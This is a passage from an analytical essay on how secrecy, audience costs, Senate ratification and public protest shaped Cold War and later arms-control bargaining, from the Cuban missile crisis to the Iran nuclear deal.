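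This appears to fit Fearon's theory. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) notes that Fearon himself used Kennedy's television speech as an example. Kennedy also worried about empty threats in conversations recorded at the White House. On 16 October he said, half joking at first, that he should have declared in September that he did not care about missiles in Cuba, because doing nothing after warning against them would increase the risks. A week later his brother Robert, the attorney general, told him that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and Kennedy agreed.

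Snyder and Borghard are nevertheless sceptical, for reasons that seem to me the right ones to press.

About 70 per cent of Americans already wanted tougher measures against Cuba before the missiles came to light, so inaction would have hurt Kennedy politically whether or not he had threatened anything. His speech also left open what he would do if Moscow refused. Khrushchev seems to have given American politics little thought. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned him before September that the missiles would cause a "political explosion" in the United States, but Khrushchev sent them anyway.

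The private half of the settlement began on the evening of 27 October, when Robert Kennedy met Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, the two men secretly agreed to trade the American Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, a NATO ally on the Soviet border, for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Wilson Center reports that the United States promised to remove the Jupiters in "four or five months".

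Kennedy had strong reasons to hide the trade. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that the United States would be "in real trouble" with its NATO allies if it seemed to want the trade. The allies might conclude that the United States would give up their defences to protect itself. A visible trade would also have given Republicans an easy way to attack Kennedy days before the congressional elections.

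The Soviet government had less to hide, since Khrushchev had openly proposed the same trade on 27 October. His aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that nobody had thought about the difficulties this would cause the White House. But once the Americans made secrecy a condition, they might not have removed the Jupiters if Khrushchev had exposed the promise. He wrote to President Kennedy on 28 October that he understood "the delicacy involved for you" and tried to get the deal confirmed in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed the letter back.

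Kurizaki's reasoning fits this bargain with the roles reversed. In his model, privacy protects the leader who receives the threat, whereas in the Cuban crisis it protected Kennedy, who made the threat. Khrushchev retreated publicly, and his colleagues held it against him when they removed him from power two years later. Only a handful of people knew that Kennedy had also made a concession. Historians cannot be sure how much Kennedy's promise mattered, because Khrushchev may have decided to withdraw before Dobrynin's report reached him.

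To keep the secret, the State Department told its embassies in Ankara and Rome to avoid any "fallacious comparison" between the dismantling of the Jupiters and the Soviet withdrawal, according to the National Security Archive. The host governments were not to help photographers, but they were not to stop them either, because stopping them would have looked mysterious. Some people still suspected a deal. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, cite a report from Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, that "almost everyone" in Italy's leadership believed there had been one.

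The National Security Archive recounts that Khrushchev's memoirs, published in 1974, mentioned the pledge, and that many scholars came to suspect a trade that depended on the Soviets keeping it secret. Kennedy's surviving advisers did not fully acknowledge the agreement until 1989, when Dobrynin described his meeting with Robert Kennedy, according to an archive study that Portside republished.

For more than a quarter of a century, the official story was that Kennedy had stood firm and Khrushchev had given way. Anyone who learned crisis management from that story could easily conclude that firmness was enough and that making concessions was weak. Bundy admitted in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that the secret had misled the administration's colleagues, successors and allies. It is difficult to show that the false lesson caused any particular later decision, but the people it misled included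 officials who might have had to handle the next crisis. Kurizaki's model leaves out this harm from secrecy.

### Do publics punish leaders who back down?

Fearon's argument depends on the penalty being real, and researchers have mostly tested for it with survey experiments. In a 2007 study, Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a hypothetical president in a foreign crisis. Some read that the president had stayed out, while others read that he had threatened force and then backed down. Respondents disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat, citing his inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

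Snyder and Borghard doubt that this carries over to real politics. A survey draws the respondent's attention to the broken threat, whereas in the news it may be one item among many. They also cite an experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz in which the penalty was much smaller when the president could point to new information that made retreat sensible, and real presidents can nearly always find such information.

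Snyder and Borghard therefore examined crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened autocracies, choosing those most likely to support the theory. They found almost no sign of audience costs. Leaders rarely issued clear ultimatums, because they wanted to keep their options open. Voters cared much more about whether a policy was wise than about whether it matched an earlier statement. They also cared about national honour, but did so whether or not their leader had made a threat.

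Their clearest case is Suez. In October 1956 Britain and France gave Egypt a 12-hour ultimatum over the Suez Canal, attacked when Egypt refused, and stopped within days under American financial pressure. Gallup had found in September that 49 per cent of the British public opposed an ultimatum of this kind and 34 per cent supported one. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent approved of Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. Eden resigned two months later because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The opposition criticised him for using force and hardly ever for stopping early.

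President Jimmy Carter suffered politically over the American hostages in Iran. By January 1980, 58 per cent of Americans already thought he should have acted more strongly, but he did not threaten military action until April. Voters who wanted a tougher policy would probably have punished him even if he had never made the threat.

Defenders of the theory answer that historians should expect to find few punished bluffs even when audience costs are large, because leaders who fear punishment avoid making threats they might not carry out. This is reasonable, but it also makes the theory hard to test against history. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that researchers can observe what happens to them afterwards.

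Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to avoid the problem by estimating audience costs indirectly. They built a model in which two countries repeatedly choose between peaceful, crisis-level and warlike actions, and a country incurs a penalty if it backs down before its opponent. They then calculated the penalties that best explain monthly records of disputes between 1993 and 2007.

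Using these estimates, they asked what would happen if one country's penalty increased, counting each pair of countries twice, once from each side. The country stood firm more often in 78 per cent of cases, and its opponent conceded more often in 75 per cent, both of which agree with Fearon. In 81 per cent of cases the country also started more disputes, since it could expect to do better in them. Even so, larger penalties usually made peace more likely overall because they discouraged opponents from starting disputes.

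These percentages come from a model that assumes a penalty for backing down and estimates its size. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco deliberately leave the source of the penalty open. It could be anger at a broken threat or the wounded national pride that Snyder and Borghard think matters more. The study also doesn't compare public threats with private ones, so it supports Fearon's account of commitment but doesn't show that making a threat public creates the commitment.

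### Do foreign governments pay attention?

If a leader would face trouble at home for backing down, that makes his threat more believable only if the other side expects the trouble. In October 2025, Takei and colleagues tested whether people expect this of a foreign leader by giving 1,404 Americans a scenario about another country and a US military base abroad. Some read that the country's leader had threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and others read that he had made no threat. The share who thought his own people would approve of him was 28.6 percentage points lower among those who read about the empty threat.

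Whether the foreign country was a democracy or a dictatorship made no significant difference, which counts against Fearon's expectation of a democratic advantage. The experiment shows that ordinary people can follow the logic when it is set out in a survey, but it does not show whether a leader like Khrushchev, with his mind already made up, would consider it.

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied real officials instead. Their subject was the long confrontation over Berlin between 1958 and 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to the city. They collected more than 18,000 American documents:

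- 3,977 State Department cables, which they used to track what Soviet officials said in private;
- 10,715 translated broadcasts and press statements, for what the Soviet side said in public;
- 3,726 White House documents, for what American leaders thought about Soviet intentions.

Katagiri and Min labelled a sample of passages by hand, by whether each suggested that Moscow was willing to use force, and trained a model on the sample to classify the rest. They also used newspaper reports to list 91 hostile actions, in most of which the Soviet side held up Western military convoys. They could then see, week by week, which kinds of signal coincided with greater alarm in the White House.

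Hostile actions had the largest effect. When the analysis was restricted to senior Soviet officials and controlled for other influences, one extra hostile action eventually raised the number of White House documents expressing alarm by 11.6 per cent of the weekly average, and one extra private threat raised it by 5.4 per cent. The estimate for a public threat was 2.8 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

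Katagiri and Min argue that Soviet public statements were harder to interpret than private messages because there was so much noise. The Soviet government made an enormous number of public statements, aimed at its own citizens, its allies and several foreign governments at once, and American officials could not easily tell which ones mattered, whereas a private message had one intended reader. They give the example of October 1973, when President Nixon put American forces on higher alert during a war in the Middle East. He meant it as a warning to Moscow, but Soviet leaders were puzzled, and many concluded that he was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

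The Berlin study is the best evidence that officials take private statements seriously, but audience costs would be hard to detect in this case. Soviet leaders did not face elections, so Fearon would not have expected their public threats to bind them tightly. State Department cables also reached the White House more directly than radio transcripts did, which may have made private statements look more influential. The most dangerous months of 1961 contain too few weeks for a useful statistical test.

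In a survey experiment, however, public threats seemed slightly more credible than private ones. For *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024), Makito Takei showed 1,203 Americans descriptions of international crises and asked how likely a country was to stand firm. The experiment used a conjoint design, which varies several features of each description at random to estimate the effect of each one. Both private and public threats made a country seem more likely to stand firm.

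Neither study measures whether the other government gave in. In the worked example above, they help estimate how strongly the target believes a threat, but not the added humiliation of yielding in public. A little humiliation would be enough to cancel out a small advantage in credibility, like the one in Takei's experiment. Evidence about that humiliation still comes mostly from individual cases such as Alaska and Cuba.

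### Secrecy can make reassurance harder

Arms control depends on reassurance at least as much as on threats. Each side needs some reason to think the other is not planning to cheat or attack. Friendly words seem to give very little reassurance, because a hostile government would use them too.

Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that this is too pessimistic. A hostile government's planning involves many people who write memos, hold meetings and give orders, and foreign intelligence services may notice. The government can reduce the risk of detection by monitoring its staff and restricting who talks to whom, but these measures make its policy worse. Kissinger's policy suffered in a similar way when he shut specialists out of his back channel.

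If a hostile plan is hard to hide, seeing no sign of one is evidence that none exists. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is hostile. If a hostile rival would show warning signs 60 per cent of the time and none appear, the chance of hostility falls to about 29 per cent. If a more secretive hostile rival would show them only 10 per cent of the time, their absence lowers the chance only to about 47 per cent.

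Yoder and Spaniel argue that a government that is good at keeping secrets is harder to trust. Governments can still negotiate in private while staying fairly open about their budgets, weapons programmes and military planning. If a government keeps all of these secret, its private assurances may carry little weight, even when they are sincere. The argument rests on a mathematical model, illustrated with Germany's behaviour in the weeks before the First World War, so it shows how reassurance could work but not how often it does.

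### Promises are different from threats

Almost all of this research concerns threats of force, while arms control consists mainly of promises, which Snyder and Borghard exclude. The results may not apply to arms control. A broken threat is usually obvious, since the deadline passes and nothing happens, but voters may not notice when their government breaks a promise to limit its weapons, and some may be glad if they do.

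Evidence about broken promises is thinner and less consistent. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, reviews the main experiments. Two of them, by Levy and colleagues and by Quek, found that people disapprove of leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then join it. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues but could not reproduce the result.

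Takei's own experiment, on reputation abroad, asked 1,515 Americans in May 2024 to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Some also read that this broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information reduced the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points and not statistically significant. Respondents still wanted to cooperate with both countries on shared concerns.

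These findings suggest that a rival faces a greater penalty than a friend for breaking its word, and American and Chinese negotiators are rivals. But the experiment concerned general public commitments, not a treaty with numerical limits and inspections, and it did not compare open promises with secret ones. A secret promise cannot create an ordinary audience cost, because the audience does not know about it.

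A secret promise must be enforced by something other than public pressure. When Kennedy secretly promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, Khrushchev could have embarrassed him by revealing the trade, and Kennedy had to expect further dealings with him over Berlin and nuclear testing. Soviet intelligence could also see whether the missiles were still there. The last of them came down in April 1963, roughly on schedule. A secret promise would have been much harder to enforce if it had concerned something less easily observed, or if a successor had to keep it without knowing the full story.

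## How voters, legislatures and movements constrain democratic leaders

President Kennedy could keep his secret promise to remove US missiles from Turkey largely on his own authority, but most arms agreements depend on more people. A president who signs a treaty needs senators to approve it, officials to carry it out and a successor who will stay in it, and negotiates with other countries knowing that any of them may refuse.

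### Bargaining at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) called this situation a *two-level game*. A leader faces foreign counterparts across one table, and legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups across another. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement (Level I), and domestic groups in each country then decide whether to ratify it, by a vote or by informal consent (Level II).

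A country's *win-set* contains every agreement that would get enough domestic support in a yes-or-no vote. The vote can't allow amendments because both countries must approve the same text, and a change by either one reopens the bargaining. Agreement is possible only if the two win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. A larger win-set also weakens that country's negotiator, because a leader whose country would accept almost anything has no good excuse for refusing a demand.

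Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". American diplomats bargained this way in the 1970s when they negotiated the return of the Panama Canal. The secretary of state repeatedly told the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

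Schelling also warned that a negotiator can tie his hands so tightly that the other side cannot meet his terms. Putnam adds that if a negotiator complains too much about his legislature, his counterpart may doubt that he can deliver anything. Putnam calls breaking a promise because one cannot deliver *involuntary defection*, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. A negotiator therefore wants the other side to believe that the proposed deal will certainly pass at home and that a slightly worse one will not.

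Publicity can change the size of a win-set. It tends to draw in people who would lose little if the talks failed, and Putnam thinks this is one reason diplomats value secrecy. In the 1980s the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public found out. President Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, when he toured the United States to rally voters behind the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate still rejected it.

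### The test-ban talks: seven inspections or three

In 1962 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban nuclear tests but disagreed mainly about underground tests. Seismic instruments could detect tremors but not always distinguish explosions from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet negotiators said each country's own instruments were good enough, and they suspected that the inspectors would be spies. In July 1962 the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, predicted that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections a year at most and probably none. In a message printed in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson wrote that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to find his missiles.

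The United States lowered its demand for inspections in stages. Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation at the Geneva disarmament conference, explained in a February 1963 letter, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, that the United States had earlier wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. That meant 12 inspections a year if Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 such tremors, and up to 20 if there were 100. In November 1962 Dean lowered the figure to between eight and ten, citing better detection methods. By March 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

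If both governments meant what they said, the United States would accept no fewer than seven inspections and the Soviet Union no more than three, so their win-sets did not overlap. Pointing to a stubborn Senate, as Schelling advised, could therefore only prolong the deadlock. Had the Soviet limit been nine, Kennedy could have used the same tactic to hold out for nine inspections instead of seven.

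| Fewest inspections the US would accept | Most the Soviet Union would accept | Possible agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | None |
| 7 | 9 | 7, 8 or 9 |
| 9 (a stricter Senate) | 9 | 9 only |
| 10 (stricter still) | 9 | None |

Only the first row uses figures from the talks, and those were bargaining positions, so the real limits may have been more flexible. The Crimson argued that by asking for only seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few. In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors took Khrushchev a new proposal to spread a fixed number of inspections over seven years. A press report on Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, said the number was believed to be 30, or slightly more than four a year. If that is right, the negotiators' real minimum was well below seven, though nobody learned whether two thirds of the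 Senate would have agreed.

In a letter to Khrushchev of 28 December 1962, which he made public the next month, Kennedy (1963) wrote that inspections were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress" but because a reliable agreement depended on them. If he had blamed Congress alone, Khrushchev could have concluded that Kennedy himself thought inspections unnecessary and only needed to manage his senators better.

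The negotiators eventually narrowed the agreement instead of settling on a number of inspections. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of July 1963 covered only the tests that each side could detect without sending inspectors into the other's territory, so it left out underground tests. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and both countries continued testing underground.

### What Dean told Kuznetsov

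The dispute over numbers was more bitter than it needed to be, because Soviet leaders said Washington had already agreed to their number. In early 1963 Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the Geneva conference that Dean had privately accepted three inspections a year when the two men met in New York the previous autumn.

Dean denied it. He wrote that when Kuznetsov asked in late October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections, he had answered "emphatically no". When they met again on 7 November, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum in which Khrushchev demanded a maximum of two or three, and then reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean replied that by "small" he meant nearer to eight or ten than to two or three.

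The American government gave its public version on 11 March 1963, in a statement at Geneva recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*. Like Dean's own account, it says that Dean mentioned eight to ten inspections on 7 November and never offered three. But it says Kuznetsov rejected all inspections at both meetings, so Dean and his own government disagreed about whether the Soviet side had offered any. Both accounts are American and were written to rebut a Soviet accusation.

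According to the American statement, a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, asked Dean's colleague Alexander Akalovsky after the November meeting to confirm what Dean had said. Timerbaev repeated the figure of eight to ten, and Akalovsky told him it was correct. This exchange makes an honest mistake harder to believe, although the statement conceded that there might have been a misunderstanding. Moscow may have relied on the vaguer conversation in October, or Soviet negotiators may have known the right number and found the wrong one useful.

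Khrushchev, at least, behaved as if he had believed the lower figure. In April 1963 he told Norman Cousins, a visiting American magazine editor, that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections on the understanding that this would satisfy Washington. He complained that the Americans had then made him look foolish. Khrushchev had an obvious interest in telling this story to an American editor. But if it is true, the misreported number led him to use up goodwill at home on a figure the United States had never accepted, and it made the American demand for eight to ten inspections look like a broken promise.

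Dean's instructions had helped create the confusion. The State Department did not want him to name a number until the Soviet Union accepted the principle of inspection, so he spoke of "small" and "appropriate" numbers. This protected the American bargaining position but left Soviet officials to guess what the Senate would accept. Putnam cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of international crises, which found that leaders seldom tried to assess the other side's domestic politics and did "pretty miserably" when they tried. An agreed written note of the figures, even unpublished, would have avoided most of this trouble.

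### What Senate approval costs

The most formal limit on an American president is the two-thirds rule for treaties, which lets 34 senators defeat one if all 100 vote. The table uses results collected by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*:

| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | Share of Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 | 76% |
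| ABM Treaty | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | 98% |
| SALT II | Carter, Democrat | No vote | – |
| INF Treaty | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 | 7% |
| New START | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | 32% |

Even a lopsided vote can follow a good deal of bargaining. In 1972 Nixon submitted the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the five-year freeze on offensive missiles, an executive agreement, to both houses. Before the votes, the military chiefs demanded new weapons, and Nixon agreed to spend more on the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. He conceded little, since Kissinger later said that the White House had been "determined" to do these things anyway.

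Senator Henry Jackson objected to the higher Soviet limits in SALT I and proposed a resolution demanding equal limits in any later agreement. The White House supported it because opposing Jackson and losing badly would have been even more humiliating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*.

Schelling's reasoning suggests that Jackson's resolution should have strengthened Kissinger's bargaining position in Moscow, and it may have done so. At Vladivostok in 1974 the two governments agreed on equal ceilings. But Jackson then attacked that framework because it left the Soviet Union with missiles that could carry heavier loads. Kreps and colleagues identify the general problem that a senator cannot reliably promise to stop asking for more once the president has signed. A president who wins concessions abroad to satisfy a critic may therefore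 face new demands from the same critic.

President Carter struggled to win Senate support for SALT II, which he signed in June 1979. He had already cancelled the B-1 bomber and spoken of eliminating nuclear weapons, and many senators thought him weak on defence. Months before the signing, an adviser calculated that the White House would have to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators. Senator Henry Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The Republican leader, Howard Baker, who wanted to be president, announced his opposition that June.

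Carter's best hope was Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn offered his support in return for a bigger defence budget. He and two colleagues asked for real growth of at least 4 to 5 per cent a year, while Carter had requested 3 per cent. Carter resisted all summer and then gave way in steps, announcing an increase of about 4 per cent on 12 December. By then, a row over Soviet troops in Cuba had delayed the hearings, and Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended the treaty's chances of ratification.

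The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the second half of August. Nobody can test this, but the Foreign Relations Committee still backed the treaty by nine votes to six in November. So the treaty seems to have failed because the concessions needed for approval kept growing while Carter bargained over them.

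In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 test ban had allowed. Polls showed that most Americans liked the idea, but the treaty failed to win even a simple majority in the Senate. Every Democrat who voted supported it, but almost no Republicans did.

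President Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for New START in 2010, so his officials courted Jon Kyl, a Republican senator with a long record of opposing arms control, in at least 30 exchanges. In May Obama promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons and the factories and laboratories that support them. After Republicans did well in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the ten-year total to about $85 billion. Kyl still withdrew his support. The White House kept the offer open and turned to another Republican senator, Bob Corker, and to former Republican secretaries of state. The Senate approved the treaty with six votes to spare.

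### Why hawkish presidents pay less

Kreps and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which senators know less than the president about whether the other country will keep its word. Each politician's preferences depend on a number, *g*, that measures how hawkish he is. If *m* is the share of national resources that his country spends on its forces, and *f* is the rival's share, he values the situation at

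(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*).

The first part is what remains for everything else after military spending. The second is the advantage of having stronger forces than the rival, which matters more to hawks. Suppose the rival spends 10 per cent and will not cut, while the United States spends 15 per cent. A dove with a *g* of 0.4 would still like to cut American spending to 10 per cent, and a hawk with a *g* of 0.9 would like to raise it to 20 per cent.

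Suppose a senator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Moscow will honour a treaty, but will vote for it only if she thinks the chance is at least 80 per cent. If a hawkish president proposes the cuts, she can vote for the treaty, because he would never cut unless he knew that Moscow would reciprocate. A dovish president might want the cuts either way, so her estimate stays at 60 per cent if he signs the treaty.

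A dovish president needs a well-informed hawk in the Senate to vouch for the treaty, and such senators can demand concessions in return. Kreps and colleagues call the extra cost a *ratification premium*. In their model, an endorsement obtained this way still carries information about the treaty. An expert senator might want $10 billion of new weapons before endorsing a sound treaty and $50 billion before endorsing a dangerous one. If she accepts $10 billion, her colleagues can infer that the treaty is sound.

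SALT I and SALT II fit this account, as do two later treaties. In 2002 George W. Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads and had no inspection system of its own. The Senate approved it unanimously. New START set a somewhat lower limit and had detailed inspections, yet it barely passed. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's national security staff, told Kreps that Bush, unlike Obama, could have said "trust us" to the senators.

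The comparison is suggestive, but two other changes complicate it. Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia had given senators a new reason to distrust it, and the two parties had moved further apart. Kreps and colleagues admit that their model cannot distinguish senators who sincerely fear a treaty from those who want to deny the other party a success, though either motive makes it harder for a president to get enough votes.

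Hawks do not always make better deals. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which a hawk has an advantage after an election because he can threaten more credibly than a dove to abandon an agreement, which lets him renegotiate it. If voters expect this, a hawk may do best to reject a mutually beneficial deal before the election.

The premium also changes what a treaty achieves. Obama's opponents got a costly modernisation programme, and his supporters got a lower limit on deployed warheads. Anyone who looked only at the treaty would have overestimated how much military effort fell. But the bargain was public. Moscow could read about the $85 billion for modernisation in the newspapers, and it does not seem to have objected.

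### Fallout, the freeze and the missiles in Europe

Protesters can make it politically harder for a leader to do nothing, even though they have no vote in the Senate. Nuclear tests in the 1950s scattered radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists found strontium-90 from the fallout in milk and children's teeth. Campaigns against testing grew in Britain, Japan and the United States. In November 1961, thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate against testing. The National Security Archive lists world public opinion among the concerns behind the American position in the test-ban talks, along with pressure from allies and fear that more countries would get the bomb.

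The dispute over inspections is enough to explain which tests the 1963 treaty banned, even if the movement had no influence on its terms. The treaty covered the tests that governments could monitor without inspectors, and these were also the ones that spread the most fallout. The timing also suggests that leaders shaped the outcome. On 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev agreed to take his missiles out of Cuba, Kennedy wrote to him that they should give priority to a test ban, as another U.S. State Department document records. After years of protests that had kept the issue alive, the crisis gave both men a reason to settle it.

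The aftermath is better evidence of the movement's influence. Once the superpowers moved their tests underground, most people no longer had to worry about fallout in their milk, and the protests dwindled. A ban on all tests took another 33 years to negotiate.

The next large wave of protest began after December 1979, when NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe starting in 1983 unless talks with Moscow made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union was already deploying its own new missile, the SS-20. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London, Rome and other European cities. In the United States, the freeze campaign called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It drew as many as a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution.

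In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which abolished all these missiles, and the protesters could claim victory. In November 1981, a few weeks after huge marches in Europe, Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The proposal was plainly meant to calm European opinion, and it became the core of the treaty.

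However, the protests failed to stop the missiles. Conservative governments won elections in West Germany and Britain in 1983, the West German parliament approved the missiles that November, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. As long as it seemed that protesters might stop the missiles, Soviet leaders had little reason to make concessions in exchange for their removal. The movement may therefore have delayed an agreement, even though it made Western leaders more eager to offer one.

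Reagan's own role is easier to see in the final stage. He had built his career on hostility to Soviet communism, so the argument about hawks applies to him. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, finds that this reputation was crucial in winning domestic support for his deals with Moscow. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. But Reagan was just as hawkish in 1983, when the talks collapsed, so his reputation alone does not explain the agreement.

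The biggest change between 1983 and 1987 was in Moscow, where Gorbachev took power in 1985. Early in 1987 he stopped making any deal on these missiles depend on limits to Reagan's missile-defence programme. He then accepted intrusive inspections and agreed to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. Goldfien thinks Gorbachev's willingness to compromise contributed at least as much as Reagan's reputation to ending the Cold War.

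These explanations account for different parts of the outcome. Gorbachev best explains why the treaty came in 1987, and Reagan's reputation helps explain why the Senate accepted it so easily. Public pressure explains why Reagan had already offered to remove every missile by the time Gorbachev wanted such an offer. Some of Reagan's officials had liked this "zero option" precisely because they expected Moscow to refuse it, much as Nixon had offered a ban on multiple warheads that he expected to fail. Protesters could not make the offer sincere, but Reagan had made it on television and would have found it awkward to withdraw when Moscow said yes.

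### Do voters lead or follow?

Voters may constrain leaders less than this suggests, because most know very little about arms control and may take their opinions from politicians they trust. In December 2010, just before the vote on New START, the Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Americans had heard a little about the treaty and 31 per cent had heard nothing, but a majority still said they supported it. Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their model for this reason.

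The sceptic is probably right that voters have little influence on the terms of a treaty. Hardly any voters had a view about how many warheads New START should count for each bomber. Senators are not afraid to go against such shallow public support, as they showed when they rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999. Specialists in the Senate had more influence. Treaties were hard to follow (Senator Lawton Chiles said of SALT II, "It hurts your head"), so most senators relied on a colleague they trusted.

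Leaders can also create the public opinion that they later cite. In the summer of 1963, Kennedy's White House worked with Cousins and other private citizens on a campaign for the test-ban treaty, which ran advertisements and gathered endorsements from scientists, clergy and business leaders. Public support grew before the Senate voted. Because Kennedy had spent weeks persuading voters, someone who saw only the final polls could wrongly conclude that he was obeying them.

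American officials spent much of the 1950s telling people that nuclear testing was safe, but a large part of the public stopped believing them and feared fallout. The nuclear freeze campaign also began outside the government, with activists and local meetings, and the Reagan administration opposed it. It is hard to argue that the government leads public opinion when opinion moves against what the government is saying. These movements did have elites of their own, since some politicians followed them and the campaigners relied on dissenting scientists.

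Public opinion seems to affect policy when people can feel the danger themselves, organise before the government has settled its policy, and have an opposition party that stands to gain from their anger. It can then force leaders to negotiate, or at least appear to. It has much less effect on the details, which few people follow.

Voters may also constrain a leader without knowing anything about the talks. Carter worried about looking weak long before most Americans had an opinion on SALT II, because he could predict what his opponents would say at the next election. This kind of influence barely shows up in polls, and keeping talks private does not remove it.

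### The Iran deal and the next president

Obama avoided the two-thirds vote by not making his nuclear deal with Iran a treaty. In 2012 American officials began meeting Iranian ones secretly in Oman, whose ruler had offered to mediate. The Americans wanted to find out whether Iran would limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The talks sped up after Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013. That November, Iran and six powers, including the United States, announced an interim deal, and journalists revealed the Oman channel at about the same time.

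Both governments had good reasons for secrecy. Many members of Congress wanted more sanctions, and Rouhani faced pressure from hardliners. If the first meetings had leaked, opponents in either country could have stopped them before there was anything to defend. In the talk summarised by the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program, Troitskiy likewise says that secret negotiations let leaders test possible trades before legislatures and parties can object.

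In May 2015, before the final agreement, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The law required Obama to submit the text to Congress and to keep the sanctions it had imposed in place while members reviewed the deal. They could then pass a resolution rejecting it.

This was a weaker control than it looked, because it reversed the burden of the treaty rule. Obama could veto a resolution of rejection, and his opponents would then need two thirds of both houses to override him. If every senator votes, a treaty needs 67 in favor, but this agreement needed only 34 to survive. The parties completed it in July 2015, and that September, 42 senators, all Democrats or their allies, blocked a final Senate vote on rejecting it.

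In March 2015, 47 Republican senators tried to influence the nuclear negotiations directly by writing an open letter to Iran's leaders. They warned that the next president could cancel an executive agreement, so Obama could not commit the United States beyond January 2017. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them.

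Putnam's idea of involuntary defection fits this case only loosely, because ratification had not failed. Obama kept his promise while in office, and his successor had never made the same promise.

The secrecy of the talks in Oman probably did not cause the withdrawal. It angered some members of Congress and several American allies, but Congress later had about two months to debate the text. Trump mainly attacked the deal's terms, because some limits on Iran would expire and the agreement did not cover its missiles. The deal was vulnerable because it had almost no Republican support, and starting the talks more openly probably would not have changed that.

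Making the Iran deal a treaty would not have guaranteed that the United States stayed in it. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The Senate had approved both almost unanimously, and neither president asked its permission to leave. Still, each treaty had lasted about 30 years, while the United States left the Iran deal in less than three. The agreements themselves may partly explain the difference, since a treaty that Republicans and Democrats both like from the start will win more votes and face less opposition later.

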